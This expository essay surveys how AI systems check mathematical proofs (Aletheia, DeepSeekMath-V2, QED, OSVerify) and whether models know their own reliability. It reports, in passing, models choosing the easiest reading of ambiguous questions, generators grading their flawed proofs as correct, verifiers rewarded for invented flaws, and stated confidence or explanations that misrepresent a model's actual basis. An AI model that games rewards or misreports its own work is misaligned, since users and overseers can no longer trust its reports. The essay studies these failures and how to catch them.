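In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 of these were too ambiguous to grade. Mathematicians judged 137 of the remaining 200 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 200 (6.5%) answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

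The generator solves few open problems, which could explain much of the contrast with the olympiad score even if the verifier is equally good at both tasks. Suppose the generator solves 70 of the 700, and the verifier passes 90% of right solutions and 22% of wrong ones. The verifier then passes 63 right solutions and about 139 wrong ones, close to the actual result. If the generator instead solves 80% of contest problems, the same verifier passes 72 right solutions and about 4 wrong ones for every 100 problems, so 94% of what it passes is right. These rates are invented, and the real ones are unknown because the experts graded only what Aletheia returned.

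Repeated revision also gives a wrong solution several chances to pass the verifier. If the verifier accepted 3% of wrong solutions in each round, and its errors were independent between rounds, about 22% of wrong solutions would pass within eight rounds.

Another 50 solutions were valid but answered the wrong question, often a trivial one. Aletheia hadn't received the database's list of conventions, so it confused different meanings of terms such as "convolution". Some problems contained copying errors, and in at least one case Erdős's own wording was flawed. When a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer. A verifier in a fresh context receives the same faulty question, so it has no basis for rejecting the solution.

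Lean wouldn't catch these errors either, so *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has a separate agent compare each formal statement with the intended theorem before proving starts.

Aletheia's base model at the time was also substantially weaker than the one behind its 93% score. Feng and colleagues later gave the 13 problems Aletheia had solved to Deep Think with that older base model, and it solved 8 of them using about twice the compute. This suggests the separate roles helped, but the comparison favours Aletheia because it leaves out the problems Aletheia failed to solve.

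Most of the 13 successes were not new mathematics. The first paper counted five new solutions, and the later one four. The rest were already in the literature, and searching for them took the experts longer than checking the proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 mix new solutions with old ones and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

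### Training a critic, and a critic for the critic

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to change the model's behaviour through training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the proof generator wrote and graded a proof in the same reply, it tended to declare the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. The generator could improve a proof when given a list of its flaws, so its main weakness was judging its own work.

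Proofs have no answer key, so Shao and colleagues began with human grades. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scored 0. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and give it a score. The verifier's reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s* was the experts' score and *s′* was the verifier's.

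Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if it invents the flaw. So Shao and colleagues used expert-graded analyses to train a meta-verifier, which reads the verifier's analysis and judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that a correct score based on an invented flaw earned little.

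The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced both quality figures, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that this meta-verifier rates highly. But better objections are useful even if the scores don't improve, because the generator uses them to revise its proofs. False objections can do harm, as GPT-4's invented criticisms of correct colourings show.

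Next, Shao and colleagues trained the generator to write a proof and then grade it. Leaving aside a requirement on format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,m$$

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the generator's own score, and *m* is the meta-verifier's grade for the generator's analysis of its proof. The table shows the reward when that analysis gets full marks (*m* = 1).

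| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator scores itself 1 | Generator scores itself 0.5 | Generator scores itself 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The generator gets a reward of 0.24 for a worthless proof if it admits the failure, and 0 if it claims success. A perfect proof gets at least 0.76 whatever the generator says about it, so the generator has no incentive to write a bad proof on purpose and admit it.

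However, this reward doesn't teach calibrated confidence. Suppose the generator believes that its proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being worthless. Scoring itself 1 earns 60% of the available self-grading marks on average, scoring itself 0.5 earns 50%, and scoring itself 0 earns 40%, so it does best by claiming full marks. Under RLCR's squared error, the best report would be 0.6. DeepSeek's reward therefore trains the model to give an honest verdict, and anyone who wants a probability has to get it another way, for example by having the proof read many separate times and counting the fraction of readings that approve it.

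As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues automated the grading by having the verifier analyse each proof many times and the meta-verifier vote on every analysis that reported a flaw. If the meta-verifier upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it upheld no reported flaw, the proof received 1, which is full marks. The remaining proofs were sent to experts or discarded. This process replaced human graders entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its grades agreed well with the experts' when checked. However, a flawed proof still receives full marks if no analysis detects the flaw, and training on that grade teaches both the generator and the verifier to accept the flaw.

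### A model that writes and checks its own proofs

DeepSeek trained with separate judges but used only the final generator in the competitions, both to write proofs and to check them in separate calls. For each hard problem, the generator started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, writing an analysis each time. It then used the analyses to revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

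Experts graded the proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. Both scores reach the gold-medal standard. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human entrant scored 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof.

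This is good evidence that a trained model can judge its own proofs, at least in contest mathematics. The finished model didn't need a second network, although training it required a critic that the generator couldn't override.

Requiring a proof to pass 64 checks is useful only if the checker rarely rejects correct proofs. If each reading had a 2% chance of rejecting a perfect proof, and the readings were independent, only 27% of perfect proofs would pass all 64. If the chance were 0.1%, 94% would pass. Training a verifier not to invent flaws therefore makes it possible to require unanimous approval, which untrained judges can seldom give.

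### A separate call to the same model

Fresh contexts alone worked less well in QED, an open system that attempts research problems without human help (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026). In its earliest version, one model wrote proofs and checked them in separate calls. The checker couldn't see the writer's reasoning, but it still often missed subtle flaws in the proofs. An and colleagues attribute this to reasoning habits that the writer and checker share.

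They don't give error rates for that version, and shared habits may not be the only cause. They also found that a checker with many jobs at once tends to miss serious problems. QED now divides the work into stages:

1. The verifier compares the statement that the proof establishes, word by word, with the original problem. Any change to an assumption or a conclusion fails the proof.
2. It checks that the proof covers every part of the problem and contains a real argument.
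3. It looks up every cited source and checks that the quoted theorem is there and applies.
4. It checks that the smaller claims in the proof combine to give the main one, and applies any extra rules that experts have supplied.
5. Only if the proof passes all of this does another verifier check it line by line.

The first stage catches a model that proves an easier theorem without saying so. It wouldn't have prevented most of Aletheia's 50 misdirected solutions, because the questions themselves were often ambiguous or wrong. Without the third stage, a high share of the citations from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 contained some error, such as a theorem that wasn't in the source.

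QED also makes the writer mark its hardest original steps and spell them out in full. When An and colleagues tested the system without this rule on two probability problems, it developed the easier half of each proof and only sketched the harder half.

Experts supplied 18 research projects, and QED solved five. GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked 214 candidate proofs. The new verifier accepted 17 of them, and experts judged all 17 correct. That is much better than the early version seems to have done, even though the same model still wrote and checked the proofs. But with only 17 accepted proofs, the actual error rate among accepted proofs could be as high as about 16%. The 17 also probably come from only a few projects, which makes them weaker evidence than 17 unrelated proofs. Experts reviewed only accepted proofs, so nobody knows how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

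### Facts the model doesn't know

QED can run models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google side by side, since one may have knowledge that another lacks. Lu and colleagues found that judges from other model families help more, which fits this idea. But in each of QED's five solved projects, models from a single developer did all the writing and checking, so its successes provide little evidence about the benefit of mixing models.

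In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested proof checking on 21 proofs of First Proof problems, ten of them wrong. A model that judged each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten. The two it missed presented false mathematical facts in a rigorous-looking form, and the model lacked the subject knowledge to recognize the errors. A model with that knowledge might have caught them.

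Sun kept the model but changed the task, requiring an agent to write out every step in detail and support each outside fact with a proof or an exact citation. The agent then rejected all 10 wrong proofs, but it also failed to verify 3 of the 11 right ones. One of these relied on the specialists' convention that the groups in question are linear, which the agent didn't know and wouldn't assume. Writing out the steps can reveal that a fact is missing, but the model still needs an outside source, another model or a person to learn whether the fact is true.

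### Proposing an error and confirming it

Long projects need an even stricter checker. Liu describes Danus, a system in which several agents build a shared collection of verified facts. In one project it collected 3,157 facts, and the main theorem depended on 499 of them. If each of those 499 had a 0.1% chance of being false, independently of the rest, the chance that all were true would be only 61%. Liu reports that Danus's verifier sometimes accepted false claims. But a checker that is merely harsher may also reject the rare correct proof that makes the search worthwhile.

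Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, respond by dividing the checker itself. Their system, OSVerify, rests on the idea that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one. It works as follows:

1. A model splits the proof into two parts, and usually splits each part again.
2. A proposer looks for errors in the whole proof and in each part, with the full text always in view.
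3. A validator considers one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this 16 times for each error.
4. The proof's score is the largest share of "serious" votes that any one error receives. If the score reaches a cut-off, the system rejects the proof.

The proposer can flag possible errors liberally because the validator removes false alarms. Both normally use the same base model, so the benefit comes from separating the tasks. With gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, AUROC on First Proof problems was 0.68 for judging whole proofs and 0.90 for judging single proposed errors. The 0.90 figure supports the claim that confirming an error is easier than judging a whole proof, but it doesn't measure the complete system because it leaves out the difficulty of finding errors. It also relies on another model, GPT-6 Astra,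 to label which proposed errors were real.

To measure the complete system, Nie and colleagues ask how many wrong proofs a checker can reject while rejecting no more than a fixed share of right ones. This determines how much work is left for experts. As before, let *a* be the generator's accuracy, and let *r* and *w* be the shares of right and wrong proofs that the checker accepts. For each right proof they find, the experts must read on average

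$$1 + \frac{(1-a)\,w}{a\,r}$$

proofs. The table shows the percentage of wrong proofs that each method rejects while rejecting at most 5% of right ones. Voting means asking the model about the whole proof 16 times and rejecting it if enough of the answers are negative.

| Method, using gpt-oss-120b | Putnam problems | Other contest problems | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment of the whole proof | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
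| Voting | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

A score of 0 means the method rejected too many correct proofs to meet the 5% limit. If one proof in 20 is correct, experts with no checker would read 20 proofs for each correct one. On First Proof problems, voting would reduce that to about 14 and OSVerify to about 9, if each keeps 95% of correct proofs.

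Raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 didn't close the gap. Voting still rejected only about 40% of wrong proofs on Putnam problems and 36% on First Proof problems. Extra votes give a more precise estimate of how likely the model is to accept a proof, but they don't change that likelihood. OSVerify uses its compute to search more thoroughly, and on Putnam problems it rejected 86% of wrong proofs, compared with 41% for voting with the same number of tokens. Rejecting a proof whenever any one of 16 judgments was negative scored 0 on both sets of problems, because it rejected more than 5% of right proofs in each.

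Nie and colleagues chose the cut-offs in the table after seeing the results, which a real user can't do. In a fairer test, they set OSVerify's cut-off using 100 other Putnam proofs known to be right. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 wrong proofs and 2 of 50 right ones. The same procedure set voting's cut-off at more than 16 negative votes out of 16, so voting rejected nothing.

The Putnam results may still overstate the trained validator's accuracy. The correct proofs in that set are official solutions written by people, while language models wrote all the incorrect ones. A validator trained on similar material could learn to tell them apart by style. Training helped much less on First Proof problems, where models wrote some of the correct proofs, but those problems are also harder and were not used in training.

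### Errors that earlier reviews missed

Experts have too little time to check all the proofs that models now produce. According to Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026, about half of them unverified. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, each presented as solving a central problem in its field. It found a significant mistake in every one. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed them.

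The main conclusions of all 11 papers still held after the errors were corrected. A filter that rejected every paper with a confirmed mistake would have discarded all of them, so the list of errors was more useful here than a pass-or-fail verdict. These 11 successes don't show how often OSVerify would raise false alarms about sound papers.

In another case, a paper written with AI help proved the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Liu, one of its authors, reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra checked an early draft in 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested repairs in the three places it affected.

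Liu also describes a manuscript on a conjecture of Joel Kamnitzer. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it, but OSVerify then caught a major error. After GPT-6 Pro fixed that error, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no problems, but OSVerify caught another error that broke the proof.

OSVerify's developers chose these cases, so its usual success rate may be lower. But models from two developers had already checked the Manin draft and missed the error, so using a different model was not enough in this case. The model that found the error was older than at least one of them, but it searched the draft in parts and tested each suspicion separately.

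## Whether a model knows more about its own reliability than an outsider

OSVerify looks for errors in a finished proof, which any model can read. But the model that wrote the proof also has its activations, which might show that it had little basis for an answer. Privileged access is information about a model's own reliability that the model has and an outside observer lacks.

If models have privileged access to information about their own reliability, a separate scorer misses that information, and it makes sense to train each model to judge itself. If they don't, any capable model with a good record of past answers can be the scorer, and one scorer can serve many generators. The success of P(True) and RLCR doesn't show whether models have this access, because an unrelated model might have judged the same answers just as well.

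### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

The standard test uses a record of questions that one model, A, has answered, with each answer marked right or wrong. Researchers train both A and another model, B, on this record to predict whether A will answer a question correctly. Since both learn from the same evidence, if A has privileged access, it should predict its own results on new questions better than B does. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an early version by Binder and colleagues from 2024, in which models predicted properties of their own replies better than other models could.

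Model A might also predict its own answers better than the other model does because A is better at predicting any model. Researchers therefore run the test in both directions, so that each model predicts itself and the other. Privileged access should give each model an advantage in predicting its own answers.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Generalized Correctness Models* with Meta's Llama3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which are similar in size and architecture. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exams. In one version the predictor received only the question, and in the other it also received the answer.

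| Prediction | Question only: accuracy | AUROC | With the answer: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama predicts Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Qwen predicts Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen predicts Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama predicts Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

From the question alone, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done as well as either model. AUROC gives no credit for that strategy, and it also shows no advantage for Llama in predicting itself. Qwen has an AUROC edge of 0.03 over Llama in predicting Qwen's answers, but it also predicts Llama's slightly better than Llama does, so it may be the better predictor.

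When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's wider knowledge. An observer who knows someone's birthday can tell that a model gave the wrong date without knowing anything about the model.

Training could damage any private information a model has, so another test had five smaller models judge their own and one another's answers without training, using P(True). Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.84. Mistral-7B scored 0.63 on its own answers, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.84 on them. In these tests, a judge's general ability mattered far more than whether it had written the answer.

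### One scorer for many models

If outsiders predict correctness this well, one scorer can learn from many models' marked answers at once. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a scorer on roughly 10,000 marked answers from each of eight models. Every training example contained the model's name, the question, the full answer, and "yes" or "no" for whether the answer was right. The scorer's confidence is the probability it gives to "yes". For comparison, they also trained eight scorers on one model's answers each.

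The joint scorer did better than the separate scorers for all eight models. Its verdicts were right 82.9% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for theirs, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher. It also did much better than Llama3-70B's own P(True), with an AUROC of 0.849 against 0.584, even though Llama3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters. In selective prediction with a 5% error rate, it let the system answer 30% more questions than Llama3-70B's own confidence did.

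The comparison with Llama's P(True) is uneven because the scorer was trained for the task and Llama was not. A fairer comparison is with Qwen3-8B trained to predict only its own correctness, which reached an AUROC of 0.835. The joint scorer, built from the same model, reached 0.867 on the same answers. It was trained on eight times as many graded answers in total, so other models' records helped more than any private knowledge that self-training used, though this doesn't rule out such knowledge.

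The joint scorer seems to rely more on the answers than on the habits of particular models. Xiao and colleagues tested this with a version that was given only the question and the chosen option, so it couldn't identify a model by its style. Removing the model's name lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. A scorer trained on a single model's record reached 0.810 with the same inputs. Much of what the joint scorer learned is therefore a general ability to spot wrong answers, the same ability an outside verifier uses.

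The joint scorer also worked on models missing from its training record. On answers from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, it had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a scorer trained on Phi-3-mini itself. On Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, it matched the scorer trained on that model. A developer who releases a new version of a model may therefore not have to build a whole new record.

Without any trivia labels, the scorer trained on exam questions ranked trivia answers as well as a scorer trained on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895. But its probabilities were less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.105 against 0.023. Refitting its scores with 5% of the trivia labels, or about 700 marked answers, reduced the error to 0.031.

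Outside scorers also work when only a model's text is available. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a small scorer with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for the models' own stated confidence. On 397 questions that some models answered correctly and others didn't, the scorer still ranked the right answers above the wrong ones, which it could not have done by estimating only how hard each question was.

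An outside scorer may still benefit indirectly from what the generator knows. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked models 20 times whether they would answer correctly and used the share of "yes" replies as a confidence score. Simple classifiers that read surface features of the text did about as well or better on three of six sets of questions. But some of those classifiers could read the model's written reasoning about its own confidence, including any doubts it expressed.

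### Questions on which two models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that the usual comparison can hide privileged access, because models tend to get the same questions right. In their tests, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems.

Suppose that models A and B are either both right or both wrong on 800 of 1,000 questions, and that a probe fitted to B's activations perfectly predicts whether B will be right. The probe would also predict A's result correctly on those 800 questions, without using any information about A. A probe on A's own activations might detect information about A's reliability that B's activations lack and still predict A's results no more accurately.

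Ashuach and colleagues therefore compared the probes on the questions that only one of the two models got right:

1. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from three factual collections and two maths collections.
2. The researchers saved each model's activations at the last token of every question, before it began to answer.
3. To predict one model's results, they fitted a probe to that model's activations and further probes to the activations of the other models. All these probes learned from the same marks.
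4. They compared the probes on all test questions, and then on only those where the two models' results differed.

They fitted the probes to all the training questions, including those where the models agreed. If they had used only disagreements, A would have been right exactly when B was wrong, so a probe on B's activations could have predicted whether A was right by reversing its prediction for B.

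On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over other models' activations. Gemma's had an advantage on factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they may just contain more information. On the disputed factual questions, each model's own activations did better than the others' in all nine combinations of model and collection. They had no advantage in maths.

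Ashuach and colleagues report that on factual questions, a model's own activations close about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC. The gain in AUROC itself is smaller. For Gemma on trivia, in a run that added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the gain was 0.034, or 6.8% of the gap. These two figures imply a rise from about 0.50, which is chance, to about 0.53. By the same calculation, none of the three models' own activations exceeded an AUROC of about 0.57 on the disputed factual questions, averaged over layers. Gains at the best single layer were larger, up to 0.08.

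The selection also puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because it removes every question on which B's signal about itself would have helped to predict A and keeps every question on which that signal misleads. This is a reasonable way to test whether private signals exist, but a scorer in use has to handle all the questions, and on the full set the advantage mostly disappeared. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that privileged access to facts exists than that it is useful.

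A difference between facts and maths is plausible. Anyone can see from a question that it concerns an obscure person, but whether a particular model learned that person's birthday depends on its training. In maths, much of the difficulty is visible in the problem. Consistent with this, the advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and grew from about the tenth or fifteenth layer, roughly where earlier research places the recall of facts.

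Even on factual questions, much of the information a probe uses is also available to an outsider. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual collections. The probes seem to learn largely which subjects a model handles well, and an outsider can learn that from a record of the model's answers.

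The main experiments covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar advantage on two of the factual collections and none on the third. The probes also read only the question, so they can't show what a model learns about its reliability while it reasons. Xi and colleagues read their probe after the reasoning but didn't compare it with probes on other models.

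Results are similar for models that answer questions about pictures. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), probes predicted how one model's accuracy would change under different image conditions. The probe on that model's own activations had a partial correlation of 0.44 with the outcome, compared with 0.35 and 0.33 for probes on two other models. The difference was within the margin of error.

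### When confidence follows consistency

Training a model to predict its own accuracy can improve its confidence estimates without giving it a way to detect its errors. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what such training teaches ten open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without written reasoning. The researchers measured a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option. They then trained a copy of each model, with a probe at its output, to predict this probability before answering.

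Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.04. After training, the probe's confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on topics held out from training. The researchers changed both the training and the way they measured confidence, so part of the rise may come from using a probe instead of a written number. Starting from this result, they investigate what the probe's confidence tracks.

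They compared it with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's answers are. With *M* options and *p*ₖ for the probability of option *k*,

$$\mathrm{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k}{\ln M}$$

Consistency is 0 when a model splits its probability evenly among the options and 1 when it is certain of one. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is about 0.88 whether or not that option is right. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if another option is right. A confidence score that follows consistency would be high in both cases.

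On medical topics missing from the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. Predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, although the model's real accuracy was often close to zero.

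In arithmetic, by contrast, confidence correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test questions. The models trained on easy addition and subtraction and harder multiplication, among other questions, and were tested on easy multiplication. The medical test topics, such as ophthalmology, were further from the training topics. When the models trained on arithmetic answered science and medical questions, their confidence followed consistency again. Across about 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

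The order of learning fits this explanation. Confidence began to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to new subjects. It began to track accuracy later, and only on the training questions and similar ones. Yax and colleagues compare the first to reading one's own state and the second to knowing one's past results, which an outside observer could also know.

The probe might pick up consistency only because the network's output encodes it directly. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency, but it largely stopped following accuracy, even on arithmetic. The network therefore represents its consistency well before it produces an answer.

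Consistency is information about the model itself, but anyone can estimate it by asking the same question many times, as semantic entropy does. The model's advantage is that it needs only a single pass through the network, which takes far less compute. *Can LLMs Introspect?* discusses a stricter definition of privileged access, under which a self-report must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same compute or less. In the paper's tests, a simple probe on the models' input, before any of the network's layers had processed it, did as well as the models, so by that standard they showed no introspection.

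*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Yi-Long Lu, 2026) suggests that probes meant to detect whether an answer is correct can instead detect whether the model endorses it. The paper examined cases where a model confidently rejected its own right answer or endorsed a wrong one. Signals derived from correctness labels often scored the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. The signal for the model's own judgement also carried over between subjects, while the signal for correctness did not. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the difference, because right answers are usually also the ones the model endorses.

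These results mean that even a model with privileged access can have trouble recognizing its firmly held errors, because its activations may look much the same whether its belief is true or false. The experiments of Yax and colleagues did not include long reasoning, in which a model might find evidence against its first answer, and they used small models compressed to save memory.

### Explaining one's own decisions

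Even if a model knows no more than an outsider about whether its answer is right, it could still know more about why it chose that answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026). A model might judge, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explain its reasons. Another model then predicted what the first would decide about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. If the explanation names the features that influenced the decision, it should improve the prediction.

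The researchers measured the share of prediction errors that the explanations removed:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of prediction errors that explanations remove. If explanations raise the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 errors in every 100 predictions, so the NSG is 30%. Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%.

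To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues swapped each explanation for one written by a model from another family that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations helped predictors more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG. The predictors were wrong about 30% of the time without explanations, so this adds roughly one percentage point of accuracy. Some of the gain could come from the models having access to their own written reasoning when they explain themselves. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, also had an advantage, though it was the smallest of the five.

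Similarity could also explain the advantage. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some researchers argue models are better at predicting models like themselves, and that a model is most like itself. The substitute explanations all came from other model families. An explanation from a closely related model might have been just as useful, and testing one would have shown whether the advantage depends on a model's access to its own network or only on similar behavior.

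Self-explanations can also mislead. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led every predictor to the wrong conclusion. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, killing the men again.

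*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) found no advantage in having a model predict its own behaviour. The paper's system searches a model's replies to real users for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt, and samples new replies to see whether the behaviour changes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that called a function with the parameters "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

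The researchers used such experiments to train Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. Each learned to predict both itself and the other, from 23,944 examples about each model. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. All four trained predictors matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation and the proposed edit.

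An earlier study by Belinda Li and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but on a narrower task, in which a prompt contained a hint and the model had to predict whether removing it would change its answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that varied behaviour requires more training data before a private signal can help. The second suggestion is in some tension with later work from Li's group. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that training a model to explain itself took much less data than training another model to explain it, so the advantage should be easiest to see when data is scarce.

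The February and August results don't directly contradict each other, because one concerns written explanations from untrained models, most of them much larger, and the other concerns yes-or-no predictions from two small models after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. Neither the February nor the August study tested whether a model can tell that an answer is right, so an advantage in explaining decisions, if real, may not extend to confidence.

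A record of a model's past behaviour also seems more useful than self-knowledge for predicting its general behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models that could read their own measured history predicted their behaviour with a correlation of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 read the same history as an outside analyst and predicted their behaviour with a correlation of 0.28.

### Information a model has but doesn't report

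A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about its reliability, but not that the model can use that information when it states its confidence in writing. The developer can also read those activations, so the information may be hidden from users and outside scorers without being private to the model.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a probe of an 8-billion-parameter model's activations gave better calibrated confidence in the model's forecasts than the model itself stated. The probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, against 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time.

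One reason may be that a model represents its stated confidence and its chance of being right separately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted one probe to each in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Both probes worked, but the cosine similarity between their weights was below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. In this model, stated confidence seems to depend on something other than the best available evidence of accuracy.

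The same gap appears when an error enters partway through a task. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes of the model's internal activations detected that an intermediate step was corrupted, but the model's stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible. A user who relied on the stated confidence would have no warning of the error.

Training can narrow this gap, as Xi and colleagues showed by teaching a model to state a probe's score. But a model trained this way can only report information that its activations contain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence and confidence from calibrated token probabilities each captured a different part of the information in one model's activations. Those activations separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.59. The model's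 decisions to abstain followed its confidence and showed no sign of extra knowledge about whether the answer was right.

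## Whether confidence holds up on new and harder questions

Confidence scores are least dependable on questions unlike those with known answers, which is where people need them most. RLCR's stated confidence was off by about 21 points on unfamiliar subjects. The confidence that Yax and colleagues had trained went back to tracking how consistent the outputs were. Conformal guarantees no longer hold when new questions differ in kind from the marked ones. Confidence can also fail when the subject stays the same but the questions get harder.

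Suppose a verifier gives each answer a high or a low score, and 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones get a high score, however hard the questions are. An engineer uses 100 marked answers, of which 80 are right, to turn these scores into confidence levels. Among the 70 answers with high scores, 64 are right, so a high score becomes a confidence of 91%. Among the 30 with low scores, 16 are right, so a low score becomes 53%. The engineer then uses the same two numbers on other questions.

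| Questions | Accuracy | High scores that are right | Low scores that are right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for fitting | 80% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| Harder | 40% | 64% | 16% | 72% |
| Easier | 95% | 98% | 84% | 83% |

The system is overconfident by 32 points on the harder questions and underconfident by 12 on the easier ones. The verifier ranks answers equally well in all three rows, with an AUROC of 0.75. Confidence is miscalibrated because the fitted probabilities depend on the 80% accuracy of the original answers as well as on the verifier.

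Psychologists described this pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found it in three older language models, whose confidence changed even less with difficulty than people's does.

### Predicting age at death

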